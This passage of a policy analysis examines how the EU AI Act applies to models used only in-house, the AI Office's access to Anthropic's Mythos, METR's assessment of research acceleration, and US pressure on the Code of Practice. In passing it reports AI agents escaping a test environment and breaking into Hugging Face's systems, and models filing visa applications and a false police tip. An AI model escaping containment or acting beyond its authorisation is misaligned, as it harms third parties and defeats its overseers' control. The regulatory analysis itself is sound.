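Lawyers disagree about whether the Act's main duties apply to a model still in development. The Commission told Soares again in September that the duties apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the company retires the model. Article 52 is probably the best evidence for this. It requires notice of a model that has not yet passed the threshold, which would make little sense if the Act did not apply to models before release.

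Critics cite two other parts of the Act. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before that point. Also, the duties fall on providers, and a company becomes the provider of a model by putting it on the market. The Next Web concludes that the Article 55 duties begin only then.

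The two positions differ less than they seem to for a model that eventually goes on sale. Once it does, the AI Office can ask how the company assessed its risks from the first day of training, and a company that had done nothing until the week before release would have trouble answering. The disagreement matters most for models that a company keeps to itself, because no sale ever gives the AI Office that chance to ask.

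The Commission's guidelines also count such a model as placed on the market if the company relies on it internally to deliver what it sells to others, or if its internal use affects people's rights in the EU. A model that screens customers' requests for dangerous content would probably qualify, and one that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot might. A model that staff have only put through a hacking test seems less likely to qualify.

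The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing, "might" constitute market placement, and that it would assess each incident individually. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". A company has to decide before a training run whether it must notify the Commission, so an assessment after an incident comes too late to inform that decision. Lagodinsky also said the Act would need updating if the exemption for unreleased models turned out to be as broad as some fear, because the danger begins when the technology exists, not when the public can use it.

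*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model falls outside the AI Act because they keep it in-house. The European Commission's FAQ is unclear on this point. One passage tells companies to notify the Commission "when developing" a systemic-risk model, while another refers to models "to be placed on the EU market". Under the second wording, a company that never intended to sell a model in Europe would not have to notify the Commission, however powerful the model was. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

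### The two models in the Hugging Face breach

The Hugging Face breach is a good test of these arguments because it involved one model that was on sale and one that was not. According to OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, a research model that the company used only internally had "the broadest confirmed role". The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, belongs to a family that was public by 9 July, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*. The table applies both readings of the Act to the breach.

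| Model | If duties run from pre-training | If duties begin with market placement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Covered | Covered once it was on sale in the EU |
| The research model, if it shares a pre-training run with a product | Covered, as a version of the same model | Disputed |
| The research model, if it had its own pre-training run | Covered only if OpenAI's internal use counts as market placement | Not covered |

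The exemption ends when a model is placed on the market. If GPT-5.6 Sol first went on sale in the EU on 9 July, the exemption covered OpenAI's test of it when the agents reached the internet on 8 July, but not when they broke into Hugging Face's systems three days later. Küsters's exemption argument therefore fits the research model better than Sol.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex notes that it is unclear how this exception applies to a model that escapes from a test environment. The exception was probably not written for such a case, because the Act defines real-world testing as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not intend to test its agents on Hugging Face.

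Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, told MLex that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. This is sensible policy, and there is a legal argument for it, since breaking into another company's servers is not research or testing in any ordinary sense. But that argument only removes the exemption, and the AI Office would still have to show that the research model was a general-purpose model on the EU market, or part of one.

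Gianmarco Gori, the legal researcher who called the Act product legislation, pointed Soares to another EU law, the Product Liability Directive. It allows manufacturers to argue that a product left their control against their will. Gori asks whether an AI company should only have to say that it didn't want an escape, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one.

Hannes Bastians and Herbosch argue that OpenAI's breach was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. If OpenAI had run the test only on the research model, or if the attack had come before GPT-5.6 was on sale, the breach would have been just as serious for Hugging Face, but the duty to report it would have rested on the Commission's disputed reading of the Act.

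OpenAI might have reported the breach anyway. It has signed the Code and had good reason to want the Commission to hear the news from OpenAI first. But a company with less to gain from good relations with Brussels would have a respectable legal argument if it declined to report a similar incident.

It is unknown whether OpenAI had notified the Commission of the research model before July. The model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so its training may well have passed the threshold, but OpenAI did not intend to release it and could have concluded that it didn't have to notify the Commission. The AI Office may have first learned of the model when it heard that the model had broken into another company.

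### Anthropic's Mythos

In spring 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it gave only a limited number of organisations access. The AI Office had no power yet to compel anyone, so what it learned about Mythos depended mostly on what Anthropic chose to share.

By mid-April, Anthropic had discussed its models with the Commission, including cybersecurity models not yet available in the EU, according to a Reuters report relayed in Mobile World Live's *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission* (2026). Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said signatories of the Code had to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". On that view, Anthropic's commitments already covered Mythos.

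AI Office director Lucilla Sioli was more cautious on 6 May. LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that she told members of the European Parliament she hoped Anthropic would have taken every precaution under the Code by the time it released Mythos to the general public, if it ever did. Her wording ties the commitments more closely to a release. She also confirmed that the talks had not given the AI Office access to the model.

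Even so, Sioli said that the office's own analysis had found significant capabilities. Because the office had no access to Mythos, that analysis presumably relied on what Anthropic had published or told officials in meetings. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* quotes Regnier as saying there had been "four or five meetings". No public record shows what Anthropic said in them, so it is unclear how much the AI Office knew about Mythos in May beyond what was public.

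OpenAI took advantage of the situation that same month by offering the Commission access to its own new model, which had similar abilities. Regnier welcomed the offer. The Commission's chances of seeing an unreleased model therefore depended partly on whether a company wanted to look more cooperative than its rival.

Commission officials were due to visit San Francisco in late May to ask for more information and for access to Mythos. One person familiar with the plans expected any access to need the US government's approval, according to the Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*.

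In June, Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that Anthropic had made the offer, but a source at ENISA said that it had "not yet been confirmed". The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the two sides were still working out the terms. Cornelißen reported that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by September.

That was about five months after the first known talks. The access also went to a cybersecurity agency, whereas the AI Office has to judge all of a model's systemic risks. There is no public confirmation that the AI Office's own staff have tested a Mythos model. It is also unknown whether Anthropic sent the Commission an Article 52 notice or a Model Report for the first Mythos.

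In May, Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August. The Commission can now demand access under Article 92 instead of waiting for an offer. But a company that does not sell the model in the EU could reply that the model is outside the Act, which would reopen the argument about market placement.

### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

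How fast a company is progressing is among the most important information about frontier AI, and no account of a single model can fully show it. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to AI helping with the research.

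The public can read the estimate, but Anthropic redacted the bulk of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR also judged that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated the acceleration, so a regulator that relied on that report would have underestimated it too.

If METR is right, reports tied to release go out of date faster than they used to. When models improve twice as fast as before, a company that uses a model internally for four months before selling it gets as far ahead of its public products as it once would have in eight months.

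EU law does not clearly require Anthropic to send this evidence to Brussels. The Article 52 notice would not reveal the acceleration, because a company that finds better training methods can build a stronger model with the same compute. The Model Documentation Form has no field for the acceleration either.

A Model Report comes closer, because it must cover the model's use in developing other models. Anthropic could not redact required information from it for the reason it gave METR, because that reason is unrelated to national security law. However, the Code does not require companies to measure how much AI speeds up their research, so Anthropic could accurately describe how it uses Fable 5.2 in its laboratories and still leave out most of the data METR saw.

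The AI Office could formally request the unredacted assessment. It would have to explain why it needed the document, which should not be difficult, since faster research leaves less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour before the next model arrives. Anthropic might object that data on its internal research do not concern a model on the EU market. That objection would be risky, because Anthropic has already shown the data to an outside evaluator and the AI Office is bound to keep them confidential.

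The AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, so its questions go beyond past incidents. There is no public sign that it has asked for the evidence behind METR's estimate.

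## US government pressure on the Code

The US government could also affect what the AI Office learns about American models. It opposed the Code before experts had finished drafting it and has attacked EU tech regulation more broadly, partly through trade talks. But since October 2026 it has told AI developers to report incidents to federal officials, much as the EU does.

### What American officials have said and done

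| Date | Action | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2022 | The US government circulates an unofficial paper against some duties for providers of general-purpose AI | The draft AI Act |
| January 2025 | President Trump calls EU tech regulation "a form of taxation" | EU digital rules in general |
| April 2025 | News emerges that the US Mission to the EU has written to the Commission and several governments | The draft Code and the AI Act |
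| April 2026 | The US Trade Representative confirms talks with the Commission | The Digital Markets Act |
| May 2026 | The Trade Representative's office says Brussels must still address regulatory matters | Barriers identified in the 2025 trade deal |
| September 2026 | The US urges a hands-off approach at a G20 meeting | AI regulation in general |
| November 2026 | Trump tells Asia-Pacific leaders that the US will not let anyone "stifle" AI | AI regulation in general |

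The objections began under President Biden, while EU governments were still negotiating the AI Act. According to *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules*, the American paper warned that risk-management duties for providers of general-purpose AI could be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible". It also objected to requiring providers to help their customers comply, which could mean disclosing trade secrets.

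An April 2025 letter from the US Mission to the EU is the clearest American criticism of the Code itself. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reported that the Mission did not want the EU to adopt the Code in its current form. The letter is not public, but Politico obtained it. *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* (Haeck, 2025) quotes its complaint that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act".

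An unnamed source in Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025) said the letter went beyond the Code and asked the EU to halt the rollout of the entire AI Act unless it addressed the American concerns. The Commission confirmed receiving the letter. It still intended to go ahead, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*.

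American trade pressure has mostly concerned other EU laws. Haeck notes that the Trump administration attacked the Digital Services Act, which covers social media, and the Digital Markets Act, which covers competition, more publicly than it did the AI rules. The talks that the Trade Representative confirmed in April 2026 were about the Digital Markets Act. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), a proposal from the think tank ITIF, also concerns that act and sets out what Washington could do if those talks failed. Section 301 is an American law that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign trade practices.

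The US Trade Representative's May 2026 statement is vaguer. Reuters' *USTR welcomes EU progress on trade deal* (2026) reports that the office wanted Brussels to address non-tariff barriers and regulatory matters, which could in principle include the AI Act. None of these statements links a tariff to the Code.

In early September 2026, about a week after the AI Office sent its first formal requests, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick hosted the G20 meeting in North Carolina. Gizmodo's *AI CEOs Try to Persuade World Leaders* describes executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia as ready to help the administration argue against strict regulation. The industry was not united, however. According to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026), Elon Musk complained that EU policy "inhibits progress", while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called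 on governments to set up safety tests.

Reports differ on what Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit on 19 November. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes the same sentence with "globalist regulation" instead, and *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) partly matches that wording. If he said "robust", the remark covers the AI Act fairly clearly. "Globalist" would fit better with plans for worldwide rules, such as those under discussion at the United Nations. He does not mention the EU in any of the three reports.

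### The American arguments and the replies

The letter called the Code excessively burdensome, but figures for the burden are hard to find. ICLE, an American think tank, told the Trade Representative that the AI Act and several other EU laws each impose, or probably will impose, direct costs of more than $100 million a year on major American tech companies. The AI Act estimate covers the whole law, so it is little help in working out what it costs to fill in the Model Documentation Form or write a Model Report.

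The Commission usually replies that the Code is voluntary and that signatories will benefit from "reduced administrative burden", as spokesperson Thomas Regnier put it. This is a good answer to complaints about the Code but not about the Act, whose duties are compulsory.

Trump has also presented EU tech rules as unfair to American companies. For general-purpose models, the text of the Act doesn't support this. The threshold for the top tier depends on training compute, and France's Mistral has the same duties as OpenAI for a model trained with the same compute. In practice, the rules still affect mainly American companies because they build most frontier models.

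Heiber, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that the draft Code unfairly set lighter requirements for smaller firms, and argued that safety should not depend only on a company's size. That is reasonable, since a small company could in theory build a dangerous model. But few small companies can afford a training run of 10^25 operations, so the lighter requirements probably matter little for the riskiest models.

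The Chamber feared that the Code would make companies reveal trade secrets to competitors, including Chinese ones. The final Code largely avoids this, because companies that build on a model do not receive the most sensitive items on the Model Documentation Form.

The Chamber also warned that hackers could steal the sensitive data that the AI Office would store. This concern is harder to dismiss, because hackers could still break in even though the Act requires officials to keep filings confidential and delete what they no longer need. A complete Model Report describes a company's defences against theft, so it would help anyone planning to steal the model. Companies that do not trust the Office's security therefore have a reason to write as little as the Code allows.

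When large tech companies asked for a delay in the summer of 2025, Regnier answered that there was "no stop the clock" and "no pause", according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). He was right about general-purpose models, whose dates did not change. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen was more conciliatory in September 2026, telling Axios (2026) that the difference between the two sides was not "so like black and white", because American courts often deal with "very similar concerns".

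### What changed in the Code

The Code did get lighter in the months around the American letter. The third draft, from March 2025, had 16 commitments on safety and security, according to the European Commission. The final version has ten. Drafters can merge commitments without dropping anything, so the count is a poor measure, but Covington, a law firm, also calls the final chapter significantly shorter and simpler. It names three commitments that disappeared from the Code:

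- Companies would have had to obtain adequate information about training content that they had not collected from the web themselves.
- Larger companies would have shared their best practices for evaluating models and assessing risks.
- Companies would have worked towards "SL4", a level of security meant to withstand most attacks by the most capable state hackers.

These were real losses for copyright holders and for security. The AI Office probably lost little information, though, because none of them was mainly a promise to send it documents. The Framework, the Model Report and the incident reports all stayed in the Code.

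An earlier change may have deprived the Office of more information. In March 2025 the drafters removed "large-scale discrimination" from the list of risks that companies must manage. If it had stayed, every Model Report would have had to address it. Now a company covers it only if it identifies that risk in its own search for other risks.

It is difficult to say how much of this the US government caused. The discrimination change came before the letter, so the letter cannot have caused it, but the administration's hostility to EU tech rules was already well known. That month, Fortune (2025) reported that European lawmakers who had helped shape the Act feared the EU was weakening the rules because of lobbying by American tech companies and pressure from the Trump administration.

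Outsiders also can't tell whether the drafters made the changes after the letter in response to the US government or to industry, because both were asking for the same thing. Haeck writes that the letter echoed what American companies and lobby groups had been saying for months. Meta had announced in February 2025, before the letter, that it would not sign the Code as it then stood.

The drafting process had about 1,000 participants. Two non-profit groups complained that big tech companies had "enjoyed structural advantages", and the tech lobby group CCIA responded that model providers made up only 5% of the participants. Members of the European Parliament pushed the other way. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said the Code should not be "designed primarily to make AI model providers happy".

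US government pressure probably strengthened the companies' bargaining position, because the Commission needed a text that the leading developers would sign and that the US administration could tolerate. But there is no public evidence of a change that the US government wanted and the industry did not.

The Code also came out ten weeks late. An AI Office official said in *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* (Kroet, 2025) that the Commission had received requests to extend the consultations. The CCIA blamed the delay on debates beyond the Act's scope. The companies' duties still began on the original date, which left them only three weeks to prepare. This may have helped the case for the Commission's lenient first year.

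### The Digital Omnibus

The 2026 Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in law enforcement, and critics accused Europe of caving in to big tech companies. According to a news report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the reform arose from businesses' complaints about overlapping rules and about red tape that made it harder to compete with American and Asian rivals.

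Some of the strongest pressure came from within Europe. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz backed looser rules for industrial AI and that Siemens called for an end to "double regulation". The US government may have influenced the debate by example. In mid-2025, CEPA described European leaders who wanted a pause because they feared falling behind the US as it loosened its own rules.

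What the EU chose to postpone suggests that American pressure was not the main cause of the delay. The EU delayed the high-risk rules, which affect many European manufacturers, but kept to the schedule for the duties on general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American companies. A reform written to please Washington would more likely have postponed the general-purpose duties instead.

The Omnibus even widened the AI Office's role. Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) explains that the Office will supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company developed both. That should give the Office a better view of products such as ChatGPT.

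The Omnibus helped companies that reject the Code, such as Meta, by removing the Commission's power to give a code general validity. There is no public evidence that an American official asked for this change, though it is the kind of change one might have asked for.

### Whether enforcement has softened

Nine American companies signed the Code despite their government's opposition. During the drafting, the AI Office official who spoke to Kroet could not say whether companies were likely to sign, but called the American ones "very proactive" and had no sense that they were pulling back because of the new administration. The later signatures support that impression, though an official who wants companies to sign has a reason to sound optimistic.

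The EU decided in 2024, before Trump returned to office, that the AI Office would have no enforcement powers in the first year, so the delay was not a concession to him either. The Office sent its first formal requests 22 days after its powers began, and it has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' escapes. Regnier warned on 11 September, just after the G20 meeting, that the Commission could recall AI models.

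The Commission has also shown signs of caution. The August requests may not have gone to OpenAI or Anthropic, and by early December the Commission had not announced a fine or a formal investigation against any American developer. But a small staff and the need to build a case that would survive in court could explain this without any American pressure.

Pressure from Washington could still have played a part without leaving public evidence. The Commission both enforces the Act and negotiates with the US on trade, and those talks are private. If it delayed an investigation of an American company during a difficult week in the trade talks, outsiders would see only that no investigation had opened. The investigations that Bloomberg expects in December or January would be a better test than anything so far, because they would publicly target two of America's most valuable AI companies.

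### American limits on what companies may send

The US government could also limit what the AI Office receives by controlling what companies send abroad. Companies may not send classified information abroad without permission, and American export controls can cover technical data as well as goods. It is unclear how far these rules apply to the documents the AI Office wants. The Commerce Department's November 2026 export rule does not seem to be an obstacle, since Business Standard describes it as restricting advanced chips in five countries, none of them in the EU.

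The only known case in which US approval was in question concerned access to Anthropic's Mythos rather than documents. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 by September, so either the US government had approved the access or its approval was not needed.

It is unknown whether any American company has used the Code's national security exception to redact a Model Report. If a company redacted classified weapons tests, the AI Office might see the company's conclusion without the evidence for it.

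### Washington's own demand for incident reports

On 9 October 2026, the day Anthropic disclosed its models' visa applications and false police tip, the White House told AI companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". The demand came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement, which calls the process "not optional" and does not mention the EU.

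Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes the October statement as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. Its legal force is doubtful. The statement refers to a memorandum of understanding the administration agreed with leading AI companies in September, which Trump has called "morally binding". The headline of a Euronews article, *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026), contrasts the pact with the EU's approach. Curi and her co-authors point out that the October statement does not explain how the government would enforce the demand or what penalties companies would face for not complying.

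The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and put Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, in charge of building a reporting system. The system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, in which users get around a model's safeguards. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the group has 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. That period would end in mid-February 2027. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

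The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The table compares the American and European arrangements.

| | Washington | Brussels |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A task force's statement and voluntary guidance | The AI Act, with more detail in the Code |
| What to report | "Incidents involving their models"; the guidance also covers near misses | Serious incidents, as the Act defines them |
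| Deadline | "Immediately" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Penalty for silence | None stated | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American demand is broader than the European one but has less force. A company that took both seriously would tell the US government about many events that it does not have to report to the EU, such as an agent defying a restriction without causing harm.

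The US federal guidance could help the AI Office. According to Hoefer, it recommends that companies preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, and analyse the root causes of each incident. The Commission's template requires only a description of the available evidence. A company that has followed the guidance will have better records when the AI Office asks for more evidence.

The AI Office could also ask a company which incidents it has reported to the US government. The company would risk a fine if it left any out, so the AI Office could use the company's American reports to check its European ones. And the demand makes it harder for American officials to argue that reporting incidents to a government in itself threatens innovation.

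The two systems could also interfere with each other. The White House presents its process as a national security matter, and an American developer will presumably contact it first. If federal officials classified some of the details, the company might be unable to share them with the AI Office. Officials could also ask a company to wait before telling a foreign regulator. There is no public sign that either has happened, and informing the White House would not remove a company's duties under the AI Act.

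The two governments could avoid such conflicts most easily by sharing reports. The AI Act allows this under a suitable confidentiality agreement, but it is unknown whether the EU and the US have one that covers AI incidents.
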